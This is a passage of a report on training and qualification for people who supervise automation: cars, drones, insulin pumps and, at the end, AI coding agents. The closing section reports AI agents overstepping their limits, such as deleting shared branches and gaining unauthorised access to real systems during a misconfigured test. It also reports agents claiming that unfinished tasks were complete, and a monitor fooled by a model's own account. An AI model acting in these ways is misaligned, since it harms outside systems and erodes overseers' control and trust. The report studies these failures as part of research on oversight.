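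The Act does not require users-in-charge to take an extra test. They will have less to do than a person supervising driver assistance, since they do not have to watch the road. But they must know whether the automated feature is on, because their legal protection depends on it. Someone who wrongly believes it is on, looks at a phone and hits a cyclist is not protected, because they were driving. Some participants in Kim and colleagues' study were unsure whether it was on just after leaving Level 3. In this case, more automation reduces the supervision required but makes it more important to know whether the feature is on.

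The European Union has instead added to what learners must know for an ordinary driving licence. Directive 2025/2205, adopted in October 2025, includes driver assistance among the required subjects. Member states have three years to write the directive into national law and another year to prepare, so the new requirement will not apply to many learners until 2029.

The new theory test will take decades to reach most drivers, because people who already have a licence will not have to take it. If people drive for about 50 years, roughly one driver in 50 is new each year. Ten years after the change, four drivers in five would still have learned under the old rules. They would include nearly everyone old enough to have bought a new car with the latest automation.

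A theory test also has to be general. It can teach that a car may stop steering when the driver turns the wheel, but makes differ, so learners will not find out what their own future car does. The test may also do little to prepare them. In the Volvo track experiment, many drivers were unprepared for a limitation they had recently been taught about, and a learner may wait years between the theory test and the first drive in such a car.

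Manufacturers are in a better position to teach the details. UN Regulation 171, which applies to driver assistance in Europe and many other countries, requires them to give clear information about how a system works and what its limits are, but drivers may not read it. A manufacturer could keep the feature locked until each driver had completed a lesson or quiz on the car's screen. That would reach people who never open a manual, and the manufacturer could revise the questions whenever it changed the software. But a borrower might use the owner's profile and skip the quiz, and a driver who has answered correctly may still wait for the car to brake when the driver needs to do it.

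### Supervisors who are not in the car

Driverless taxis and shuttles have no driver to educate, but they still need people to support them remotely. Regulators distinguish two jobs, and California's 2026 rules set standards for both. A remote driver steers and brakes the vehicle from another location. A remote assistant responds to requests from the vehicle's software, for instance by confirming that the vehicle can pass a parked lorry, but the software still does the driving.

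Remote drivers need ordinary driving skill and have to allow for the delay in the video link. If the delay is half a second, a car going 30 miles an hour is almost seven metres ahead of where the screen shows it. Remote assistants need to know what the vehicle will do with their answers, but they do not need to be good at steering. For example, an assistant who confirms that the way past a lorry is clear needs to know whether the car will still check for a pedestrian stepping out from behind it. An assistant who wrongly assumes it will may answer too quickly, and one who wrongly assumes it will not may hold up traffic unnecessarily.

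Germany sets the highest formal requirement. Its 2021 law on autonomous driving requires each driverless vehicle to have a "technical supervisor", who can switch it off remotely or approve a manoeuvre it proposes, but doesn't have to watch it continuously. Under the ordinance that followed in 2022, a technical supervisor needed an engineering degree or a technician's qualification in a relevant field, training from the manufacturer and a driving licence for that class of vehicle. Driving a bus in Germany requires no knowledge of engineering, so the original ordinance set a higher technical requirement for supervising a driverless bus than for driving an ordinary one.

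There are reasons to demand more of the supervisor than of the driver. A supervisor may be responsible for several vehicles and mainly deals with one when it meets a situation it cannot handle, which is the kind of job Bainbridge described. An engineer may also find it easier to understand how a sensor can fail. But the gaps that Sarter and Woods found in pilots' knowledge concerned one particular system. The manufacturer's training addresses such gaps more directly than a degree does, and requiring a degree could exclude experienced bus drivers who know how traffic behaves.

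Britain has put more of the duty on organisations. For journeys with no user-in-charge, the Automated Vehicles Act requires a licensed operator to oversee the vehicle and deal with problems that arise. This resembles the proposed American drone rules, and in both cases it is an open question how closely a regulator will examine the operator's training.

### What the different rules require

These rules do not form a single scale on which more automation means a lower requirement. They differ in what a person has to know and in whether that knowledge belongs to one product:

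| Rule | What the person must have | Specific to one product? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US simplified flight controls | Training and an endorsement; beginners also take a practical test | Yes | In force |
| US proposed Part 108, flight coordinators | Training from the operator and five hours' experience | Partly | Final rule under review |
| Online tests for recreational drones | Knowledge of general safety rules | No | In force |
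| EU Directive 2025/2205 | Knowledge of driver assistance, as part of the ordinary theory test | No | Adopted; national laws due by late 2028 |
| UK user-in-charge | An ordinary driving licence | No | Act passed; full system planned for late 2027 |
| German technical supervisor | A technical qualification, the manufacturer's training and a driving licence | Partly | Law in force since 2021 |

Supervisors generally need less manual skill as the machine does more, but their need for product knowledge does not follow the same pattern. Product knowledge matters most when a person must supervise closely, as with driver assistance, yet the law requires the least of it there. Drivers received driver assistance as a feature of a car they were already licensed to drive, so no regulator had to approve them as supervisors of it. Drone companies had to ask for permission to fly drones out of sight, which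 gave the FAA a reason to write down what their staff should know.

A qualification for one product can become outdated, because products change after people qualify on them. A manufacturer can update a car's software overnight and change when the car brakes or how it signals that it has stopped steering. A certificate that names only the make and model would still look valid. Airlines use the FAA's grades of differences training to deal with such changes. A rule for cars or drones that relied on product knowledge would need some equivalent, even if only a short lesson whenever an update changes what the supervisor should expect.

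### Missing evidence on safety

No accident record yet shows whether these newer approaches make people safer supervisors. Part 108 is not in force, the European theory test has not changed, and there were no simplified aircraft when the FAA wrote its endorsement. The online drone tests are older, but accident figures from before and after their introduction would be hard to interpret because drones improved and other rules changed over the same years.

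Even with good records, researchers would need a great many flight hours to detect the effect of training from accident rates alone. Suppose drone operators with basic training have one serious accident per 100,000 flight hours, and better training would halve that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 70 accidents in total, which means around 4.5 million flight hours with each kind of training. They would also have to separate the effect of training from other ways careful operators differ, such as better maintenance and newer aircraft.

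Part 108 would make some of this easier, because operators would have to report total flight data to the FAA every month. The agency could compare operators that fly the same model in similar places, provided it also recorded how each one trained its coordinators. The FAA also proposes to run validation tests before letting a certificate holder's coordinator watch more aircraft, so it would not have to wait for accidents. During a test, examiners could cut one drone's radio link without warning and ask the coordinator what the drone will do next.

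## Should ordinary users have to qualify for automated products?

Drone companies train their flight coordinators, but someone who buys a car that steers itself has no employer to train them. Two countries have begun light checks on these drivers.

In April 2026 the Netherlands approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which is a driver-assistance system despite its name, as The Next Web reported in *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026). Before using it for the first time, a driver has to complete a tutorial and pass a quiz on the car's screen. According to Stumpf's *Tesla Drivers Must Pass A Quiz To Enable FSD In Europe*, the driver has to pick the image in which the feature is active and answer whether the driver is responsible for safe operation while it is active.

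China may go further. A draft standard from its industry ministry, MIIT's *Safety requirements of combined driver assistance system* (2025), would keep driver assistance locked until the car had confirmed that the driver had completed training and had read and understood the instructions. Caixin's *China Sets Safety Requirements for Assisted Driving* (2026) reports that the final standard takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has rules on user instructions and training. According to Gasgoo's *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles*, about 70% of new passenger cars in China have such systems, so even a short lesson would reach many people.

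The dispute is whether checks like these should grow into a real qualification, specific to the product, that a person could fail.

### The case for a product test

*What Do We Tell the Drivers?* (2019), by Stephen Casner and Edwin Hutchins, makes the fullest case for requiring ordinary users to qualify. It proposes minimum training standards for anyone who drives a partly automated car, whether they own, rent or borrow it. Casner studied pilots at NASA, and Hutchins is a cognitive scientist.

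Their first reason is that cars differ in ways a general licence cannot cover. A "lane-keeping" system may steer by itself, push back when the car drifts out of its lane, or only sound a warning. Some limits depend on where the maker put the sensors, which drivers of older cars never had to think about. A splash of mud can disable a radar unit in the grille, a mattress on the roof can block the camera, and a child's sticker on the bumper can cover the rear radar.

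Another reason is that the maker relies on the driver to catch the machine's failures, which makes the driver part of the safety system. Engineers test every other part. Before the Dutch approval, Tesla carried out 4,500 track tests and 13,000 ride-along evaluations and had to meet more than 400 requirements, while the driver is asked two questions.

A lesson on the car's screen also takes only ten minutes, which is very little compared with the years someone will drive the car. Most drivers in Greatbatch's study completed such lessons without being told to. Steve Gooding, director of a British motoring charity, was more cautious in the RAC Foundation's *More not less driver training needed for semi-automated cars* (2020). He welcomed evidence that training can prepare drivers to take over safely, but thought the hard part would be getting them to do it, since few people read a car's manual.

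Casner and Hutchins also appeal to the history of aviation. The American airline crash rate stopped improving in the late 1960s. It did not drop immediately when regulators required new warning systems, and it stayed level while advanced autopilots spread to about half the fleet by 1996. It fell again in the late 1990s and early 2000s, when airlines began teaching pilots about automation, the limits of their own attention and working as a team with the machine.

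The timing suggests that the teaching may have caused the fall, but doesn't prove it. In the same years, airliners got better terrain warnings, which compare an aircraft's position with a stored map, and airlines gained more data on minor incidents.

### Why drivers are not pilots

Airlines select their pilots, pay them to train, check them repeatedly and usually put two of them in the cockpit. Casner and Hutchins accept that drivers have had far less selection and training, but don't see this as a reason to leave them untaught. The difference still limits what a test could achieve. Pilots keep learning after their first course from a more experienced colleague in the next seat, whereas most drivers have nobody beside them who knows the system better than they do.

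The record of driver education is also discouraging. American high schools gradually dropped it, partly because studies found that teenagers who took the classes crashed about as often as those who did not. Casner and Hutchins reply that most teenage crashes came from aggression or alcohol, which lessons in handling a car do little to change. They argue that a student who sees automation fail in a simulator may learn from it. That is plausible, but misuse of automation has similar causes. One of the two BlueCruise drivers had been drinking and the other was distracted, and a product test might not have changed how either of them behaved.

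A single test on the day of purchase would also not show what someone remembers later. Drivers in Beggiato and Krems's experiment lost track of problems they had only read about, and Casner and Hutchins's list of what drivers should know includes the warning that people forget details they once learned well.

Borrowers and renters may never take the test. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* addresses its safety instructions to the owner and "anyone you authorise", which in practice leaves the owner to pass them on. Casner and Hutchins compare the manufacturers' position to a prisoner's dilemma, because each maker depends on its rivals to teach the people who will borrow its cars but gains little by teaching the people who will borrow its rivals' cars. They recommend teaching ideas that apply across makes, such as the difference between a feature that is on and one that is only available.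 A rule could also apply to the driver instead of the car, as the Chinese draft appears to do, but the car would then have to identify the driver, which raises privacy questions.

### Who takes the blame?

A more serious objection is that a test could protect the maker better than the user. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) describes how blame for an accident can fall on a person who had little control over the machine. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

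Her example from aviation shows how a certificate can contribute. Under the certification rules she describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If it does so and the aircraft still crashes, the autopilot has met its standard, so only the pilot can be said to have failed.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car did not work while Uber's software was driving. The safety driver, whom Uber had trained and paid, had been looking down. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

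Tesla's second question fits Elish's account uncomfortably well. It barely tests knowledge, since the right answer is obvious, and it could leave the company with a record that the driver accepted responsibility. Elish does not discuss tests for car buyers, however, and she writes about public perceptions of blame rather than the law.

Neogi and colleagues describe the underlying problem as an authority–responsibility mismatch, in which one party has the authority to carry out an action and another is responsible for the outcome. The responsible party then has the extra task of monitoring the other. In driver assistance, the car has authority over the steering and the driver is responsible for where it goes. Their own example is an air taxi with an automatic hover mode. If the mode engages by itself below a certain speed, the pilot may have to check the displays often to stay safe. A different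 design could spare the pilot some of that work, so designers should ask whether they can remove a monitoring task before anyone trains people to do it.

They add that people are poor at passive watching but not at monitoring in general. A test that asks drivers to promise constant attention does not make their watching less passive.

Leveson, who helped to analyse the autopilot that dropped its altitude limit, argues that operators' errors result from the environment they work in. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies her work to AI and lists four things that anyone controlling a process needs: a goal, a way to act on the process, a way to observe its state, and a model of how it behaves. A qualification mainly improves the model. It cannot help a driver observe a change that the car does not display. The paper also cites the official finding on a fatal Tesla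 crash in Florida in 2016, that the car's design let the driver rely on it too much and stay disengaged for long periods.

Users should still be taught, because an untrained driver also gets the blame, but any test should come with conditions. The law could provide that a pass does not reduce the maker's liability. The regulator could also collect the results and treat them as evidence about the product. If a third of attentive buyers cannot tell from a picture of the display whether the car is steering, the maker should probably fix the display before revising the training.

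### Patients who supervise an insulin pump

Ordinary people already take charge of a safety-critical machine, the automated insulin delivery system, after structured training. People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too much insulin can make them lose consciousness, and too little can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. An automated system links a glucose sensor under the skin to a pump. Every few minutes, its software predicts the wearer's glucose level and adjusts the flow of insulin.

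Most of these systems still need the wearer to announce meals, and somebody has to notice when a sensor or pump fails. In the United States, a clinician prescribes the system, and a diabetes educator or a trainer from the manufacturer teaches the wearer, or the parents if the wearer is a child.

Training on automated insulin delivery systems covers their modes in some detail. In 2019, Laurel Messer and colleagues at the University of Colorado published CARES, a framework for explaining these systems. It covers how the system calculates a dose, which settings the user can adjust, when the system reverts to fixed doses, what the user most needs to learn, and how the sensor works and shares its data.

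Tandem's Control-IQ, a widely used system, shows why users need a separate lesson on when the pump reverts to preset rates. Its normal glucose target is 112.5 to 160 milligrams per decilitre. The sleep setting narrows this range to 112.5 to 120 and stops the automatic correction doses, while the exercise setting raises the range to 140 to 160. If no sensor reading arrives for 20 minutes, the software stops adjusting the dose and the pump returns to preset rates. This indirect mode change can happen while the wearer is asleep.

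Wearers also learn what the pump cannot detect. The small tube that carries insulin under the skin can slip out while the pump goes on recording normal delivery. A wearer whose glucose stays high for no clear reason therefore has to suspect that the tube has slipped, test for ketones and inject insulin by hand. But the software has no record of insulin from a syringe and may deliver more on top of it, so the wearer has to allow for the extra dose.

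Control-IQ's measured outcomes are good. In a six-month trial published by Sue Brown and colleagues in 2019, 112 people used Control-IQ and 56 used a sensor and an ordinary pump. The Control-IQ group's share of time in the healthy glucose range rose from 61% to 71%, or more than two extra hours a day, while the other group stayed at 59%. Nobody in either group had severe low glucose. One person in the Control-IQ group developed ketoacidosis after the pump's tubing failed, a kind of failure the software cannot detect.

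The trial compared different devices but did not compare different training, so it cannot show how much the training contributed. It does show that ordinary people, some as young as 14, can supervise such a machine safely with training and support.

Training did not make up for an awkward design, however. Cari Berget and colleagues followed 92 young people who used an earlier system, Medtronic's 670G, which often dropped out of its automatic mode and asked the user to do something. Their use of that mode fell from about 66% of the time in the first month to about 51% in the sixth, and nearly a third stopped using it.

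Two objections to testing drivers, that they forget what they learned and that people borrow cars, apply less to insulin pumps. Patients visit their clinic several times a year, so staff can notice what they have forgotten, and people don't borrow each other's pumps. Parents, grandparents and school staff do share responsibility for a child's pump, though, and each of them has to know what to do when it raises an alarm. Wearers also have a stronger motive to learn than most drivers, because the pump constantly affects their health.

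### When an update changes the product

A quiz that drivers take only before first use cannot cover what later versions of the software will do. The Dutch authority approved version 2026.3.6 of Tesla's software. A day earlier, according to The Next Web, Elon Musk had described a coming version built on a model with ten times as many parameters.

Safety updates can also change the supervisor's job. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States by sending them new software to strengthen its checks on drivers who use Autopilot.

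The insulin makers have a precedent here. When American regulators cleared Control-IQ in December 2019, people who already wore a compatible Tandem pump could add it by downloading new software. They first needed a new prescription and had to complete online training. This worked because the update was a single large change that everyone could recognise as one. Cars receive many smaller updates, so a rule would have to specify which of them call for a new lesson:

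| Possible trigger for retraining | What it would catch | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every software update | Any change | Drivers would soon click through lessons on changes that do not matter |
| An update that changes what the user should expect | Changes that affect supervision | Somebody has to classify each update honestly |
| A fixed interval, such as a year | Forgetting | A change could arrive the day after the lesson |
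| A long gap in use | Rusty owners and occasional borrowers | Regular users may also have lost part of what they knew |
| Repeated attention warnings or a late takeover | People who are visibly struggling | It acts after the danger, and misses people who have not yet met the failure |

If a car received an update every month and each one required a ten-minute lesson, its owner would spend two hours a year on lessons. The best single choice is to require lessons only for updates that change what the user should expect, because this takes little time and addresses the actual problem. The FAA grades differences between aircraft in a similar way. As the 737 MAX showed, this approach depends on the maker being honest about what changed.

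Casner and Hutchins point out that when a car relies on trained networks, the only way to find out what it will do in a given situation is to try it. An update may therefore change the car's behaviour in ways that even an honest maker cannot list. The maker could still replay a fixed set of test situations after each update and tell drivers if any of the car's responses had changed.

### Alternatives to a test

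Many regulators and researchers would rather change the product than test the user. Driver monitoring is the most common proposal. The NTSB asked in 2020 for performance standards that would keep drivers engaged and account for foreseeable misuse, according to Streetsblog USA's *How Automakers Can Stop Humans From Over Relying on Automated Safety Tech* (2022). Progress was slow, and when IIHS rated the safeguards on 14 driver assistance systems in 2024, it judged one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. MIIT's draft would require cars travelling above 10 kilometres an hour to check both the driver's hands and gaze.

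Monitoring changes behaviour, but not always as intended. In another IIHS study from 2024, 14 people drove a Tesla for a month. They learned to do just enough to silence the attention reminders, and they did other things more often around each reminder. That car checked for hands on the wheel, which a nudge can satisfy. Cameras that track the eyes are harder to satisfy this way. Monitoring can catch drivers who aren't watching, but it can't detect wrong expectations. In Volvo's track experiment, nearly all the drivers who hit the obstacle were looking at the road. A qualification is meant for drivers like these, who watch without knowing what to expect.

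A maker can also unlock features as the user demonstrates safe use. In 2021 Tesla first offered a test version of Full Self-Driving to owners who had earned a perfect "safety score" over a week and at least 100 miles. The score rewarded careful driving, such as avoiding hard braking and not following too closely, which is weak evidence that someone understands the software. Tesla lowered the threshold over the next year and then dropped it. There is better evidence for granting privileges in stages to learner drivers, for instance by restricting night driving at first. A 2011 Cochrane review by Kelly Russell and colleagues found that under such schemes, crash rates among 16-year-olds typically fell by about 15% in the first year, although part of the effect may come from teenagers driving less.

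Fewer and clearer modes reduce what users must learn, and drivers have made fewer mode errors in cars with only one kind of automation. The iLet insulin pump is a stronger example. It needs only the wearer's weight to start, and wearers say whether a meal is usual-sized, smaller or larger instead of counting carbohydrates. In a 2022 trial with 326 people, a standard measure of average glucose fell from 7.9% to 7.3% over 13 weeks among those who used the pump, while the comparison group stayed at 7.7%. However, wearers have less control, and some who already manage their glucose closely may want more.

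Limits on marketing are less burdensome still. The Chinese government's *Guide to Access, Recall and Online Updates for Intelligent Connected Vehicles* forbids names and advertising that suggest driver assistance can drive by itself. China Daily's *China proposes national safety standards for level-2 driver assistance systems* gives "zero takeover" as an example of the kind of phrase regulators want to curb. A 2020 experiment for the AAA Foundation gives some support for such limits. Ninety people learned about the same system under one of two names, "AutonoDrive" or "DriveAssist". Afterwards, 42% of the AutonoDrive group said the name had made the system sound more capable than it was, compared with 11% of the DriveAssist group. The two introductions also differed in emphasis, so the name alone may not explain the whole gap. Even when a name is honest, drivers cannot learn from it what the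 car will do about a stationary vehicle.

The most complete remedy is a design that needs no supervisor. Automatic emergency braking goes part of the way, because the person drives and the machine is the backup. IIHS research found that cars with it and a collision warning had about half as many rear-end crashes as cars without. Google's self-driving car programme went further. Elish notes that it gave up on having a person take over in difficult moments because it could not solve the problem of handing over control. The programme became Waymo, whose researchers reported in 2025 that its driverless taxis had roughly four-fifths fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles.

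A passenger in such a taxi needs no qualification, but some supervision remains. Waymo employs remote staff to help its cars. Designers also find it hard to replace people's ability to handle failures that no procedure covers. Neogi and colleagues cite a study of major incidents in which pilots averted a possible catastrophe. Equipment had malfunctioned in 55% of them, and in more than 45% of those cases no checklist covered the malfunction. A product can do without a supervisor only if it can handle such failures itself or stop safely when one occurs. A car can often pull over, but an insulin pump that stopped would put its wearer in danger within hours.

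For these reasons, requiring a qualification makes most sense when a product still depends on close supervision and its maker has already removed as much confusion as it can. Barshi likewise describes training as what remains to be done "in the absence of better design".

### What a test might contain

The following sketch is only an illustration. It applies the three things that a supervisor has to know to a car with driver assistance and to an insulin pump:

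| What the user must know | Task for a driver | Task for a pump wearer or parent |
|---|---|---|
| What the product does | Look at the display for two seconds, then name what the car is controlling | Name the active setting and the glucose range it aims for |
| What it does not do | Watch a clip in which the vehicle ahead swerves to reveal a stopped car, and brake in time | Respond to glucose that stays high while the pump records normal delivery |
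| When its state changes | Steer around an obstacle in an empty car park, then say whether the car is steering again | Say what the pump will do 20 minutes after the sensor stops sending readings |

In most of these tasks, the user has to predict or act rather than give a definition. The clip should appear without a hint, some weeks after the lesson, among clips in which the car copes well. It should test for what Barshi calls "proper paranoia", a readiness for a reliable machine to do something unexpected at any minute.

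Casner and Hutchins would add test questions about the users and about when to use the product. Vigilance drops within about 15 to 20 minutes of monitoring, so a tired driver who switches on the automation to be safe is making a mistake. Casner and Hutchins also mention a study in which drivers moved their feet away from the brake pedal once the car was driving itself, and sometimes tucked them under the pedal. During a test in a parked car, drivers could show where their right foot should rest.

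Someone would have to try the scheme on real buyers before making it compulsory, with a comparison group that received only the manual. Writing the test questions could also reveal design faults. For example, if a car gives no sign when it stops steering, the examiner cannot write a fair question about whether it is steering, and the maker has to fix that before anyone can take the test.

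## Can people be qualified to supervise AI agents?

The maker of a car or an insulin pump can list the machine's main states and say roughly what it does in each, so an examiner has something to ask about. A supervisor of an AI agent also needs to know what the agent does, what it does not do, and when its state changes, but all three are harder to learn. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which write software, run commands and change files for a user, because programmers were the first to use agents on a large scale.

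### Ability without a specification

An autopilot follows rules that its designers wrote down, so Rushby could compare those rules with a pilot's beliefs. An agent's abilities come from a trained model, and nobody has a complete list of them. People find out what an agent can do by trying it, and they can infer less from one success than they could with an autopilot.

Models are uneven even on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model answered each question several times. The best five models were right 96 to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the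 variants. Almost three-quarters of all wrong answers involved understanding a picture.

The researchers started from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and they tested single answers instead of long tasks, so the results don't measure how often agents fail at work. But they do show why a user who has watched an agent read one chart correctly can't assume that it will read the next one correctly. The user may be relying on a rule whose exceptions nobody has written down, whereas Javaux's pilots had once learned the condition they forgot.

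Users also have to know how far an agent will go in carrying out a request. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, gives examples adapted from the company's internal log. One user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a software project, and it tried to delete the copies on a shared server. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Both agents were trying to help, but they went further than the user had clearly authorised.

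Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. About two-thirds said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was taking the wrong approach, and half said they did so because it had changed more than they asked. Two in five said they often found that an agent had reported a task as complete when parts were missing or broken.

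Many users nevertheless feel that they understand their agents. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 software practitioners. Of these, 73% believed they fully understood what their agents did, yet 63% doubted agents' claims about their own actions. Interviews in the study suggest how people can hold both views. Interviewees were confident about what they could see, such as the changes to a file, but much less sure how the agent decided what to do or when to ask permission.

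### States that a user may have to track

The model is only one part of an agent. What the agent can do at a given moment also depends on its settings, its tools and the computer it runs on, and the user is not the only one who can change them.

| State | How it can change without a command at that moment | What the user may wrongly believe |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The vendor changes the default, or the software switches after repeated blocks | The agent will ask before it deletes anything |
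| Connected tools | The agent finds a new tool during a task, or an outside service alters one | The agent can read the calendar but not send invitations |
| Network access | Someone sets up the computer wrongly | The agent cannot reach anything outside |
| Context, the text that the model can take into account at once | The software shortens or clears a long conversation | The limit set this morning still applies |
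| Model version | The vendor replaces the model | The agent will do this task as well as it did last week |
| Helper agents | The agent starts others to do parts of the work | Only one agent is acting |

Permissions work like the modes of an autopilot. Claude Code used to ask the user before it ran most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on several plans would start in "auto mode", in which an automated check reviews the agent's actions and blocks risky ones. Users who had chosen their own default kept it. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This is an indirect mode change, like the Boeing 737's reversion to level change, but a user who suddenly starts getting requests has a good chance of noticing it.

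Nearly half of command-line users of Claude Code had given it standing permission to run almost any command, often by allowing every program written in a common language such as Python. Auto mode suspends these permissions, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode. A user who leaves auto mode to check each action personally could therefore let through commands that the automated check would have examined.

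Tools can also change during a task. Yan (2026) explains in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that agents can discover tools from many services while they work, and that no central authority checks whether a tool's name and description cover everything it does. A quarter of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey often lost progress after an unexpected context reset. One of Salerno's interviewees said that a person "can't perceive" what helper agents are doing or which instructions they are using.

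An airliner's crew can read its current modes off one display, but an agent's user may have to check a settings file, a log and the vendor's announcements to find the equivalent information. Training in how to supervise an agent after an update would help users handle a new model version, but not a network connection that nobody knows is open.

### A test that was connected to the internet

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes four cases of this kind. An outside partner had built cybersecurity exercises to test Claude models. The instructions said that the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, the models gained unauthorised access to real systems outside the test.

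Anthropic found three of the incidents only afterwards, by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July. That search missed some transcripts from tests that had also been online. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, in those transcripts. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

As on the Royal Majesty, the people responsible for the system were wrong about its state. The testers were specialists, so better general knowledge of AI would probably not have helped them. They needed a check on this setup that did not depend on its description, such as trying to reach an outside address from the test computer before starting the exercise.

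The models' own statements were a poor substitute for such a check. In July, Anthropic said the models seemed to have acted as they did because they believed the outside systems were part of the simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. The models had considerable evidence that they were on the real internet, but tended to interpret it in ways that justified continuing. Anthropic also tested a newer automated monitor that reads models' reasoning, and found that it would have missed one of the incidents because it accepted the model's account of its surroundings.

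Knowing the true state would not have solved the whole problem, since one model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. Anthropic judged the models' behaviour reckless, not just mistaken, but also concluded that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented the incidents. Of these two factors, the isolation was the one a supervisor could have verified in advance.

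### How people answer requests for approval

Requests for approval are the most visible part of supervising an agent. Before running a command, the agent stops and shows it to the user, who allows or refuses it. In Claude Code, users allow 97% of these requests, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before it starts work.

People may approve most requests without being careless, because most requests are harmless. To test whether people catch the dangerous ones, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to use the agent in a practice environment. Partway through each session, it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, much as Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens had planted false annunciations in a 747 simulator. Only 13.6% of the testers refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check blocked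 89% of the same commands.

The company used these results to justify a change to its own product. The testers also had little to lose because the work was not theirs, so developers protecting their own projects might do better. Still, a gap of 75 percentage points is hard to dismiss, and the decline over a session is what we would expect from Bainbridge's account of monitoring.

Independent surveys found similar results. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, just under half said they read requests carefully, and a third said they had grown less careful over time. Wu and colleagues found that 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were almost as likely to do this (61%). Code review can miss harmful actions, because a command can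 delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code.

Sometimes even a person who reads an agent's requests carefully lacks the information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of failures involving agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of them the user had allowed actions automatically. In 31 the request was uninformative. For instance, it named a script to run but did not show what the script would do. A user can't tell what such a script will do before approving it unless they open it and can understand it.

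Clearer descriptions may help people without technical training. Yan asked 113 Americans who worked outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Each approval request described the action in plain language. Participants who decided on each action blocked 60% of the excessive ones, far more than the 14% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Yan's participants answered only 18 requests and had no technical commands to decipher. Some of the excessive actions were also mild, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone allowed.

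Yan also tested whether people would do better by setting rules beforehand. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. The share of excessive actions this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who decided case by case, though the size of the gap is uncertain because part of the group joined after the random assignment had ended. The group set few limits in advance, choosing "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, and when the requests came it approved two-thirds of the excessive actions.

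### What experience and expertise change

People supervise differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people used Claude Code when manual approval was still the default:

| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approved every action automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupted the agent | 5% | About 9% |

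A turn is the work an agent does between receiving an instruction and next stopping. Anthropic interprets the figures as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, and it resembles the move from in the loop to on the loop. But someone who approves every step has little need to interrupt, so interruptions would rise with automatic approvals even if people became no better at noticing trouble. People who disliked the agent may also have stopped using it before they became experienced.

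The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five reasons Anthropic lists was that the agent was about to do something dangerous. A third of developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they had stepped in for that reason, though they were reporting whether they had ever done so, not how often.

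Knowledge of the subject seems to matter. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. An AI model read each transcript and rated how much the user knew about the task. Novices' sessions ended in success, with evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up without producing any code, compared with 5 to 7% of the others.

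A background in programming made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. An accountant who knows which rules a script must enforce can catch its mistakes without being able to write it. This suggests that a qualification for supervising agents should depend on the work the agent does, and that no single certificate would prepare someone to oversee both bookkeeping and medical records.

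The study has two weaknesses as evidence about supervision. The model rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected the agent or the reverse, so a session that went well could have made its user look more expert. Users can also finish a task without doing it safely. Expert users set off about 12 actions with each instruction, against five for novices, which gives them more to oversee.

Awareness of danger seems to help less than knowledge of the subject. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't show that awareness makes people careless, and the two groups may differ in other ways. But it doesn't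 support the idea that teaching people about past incidents would make them check more closely.

### What European law requires

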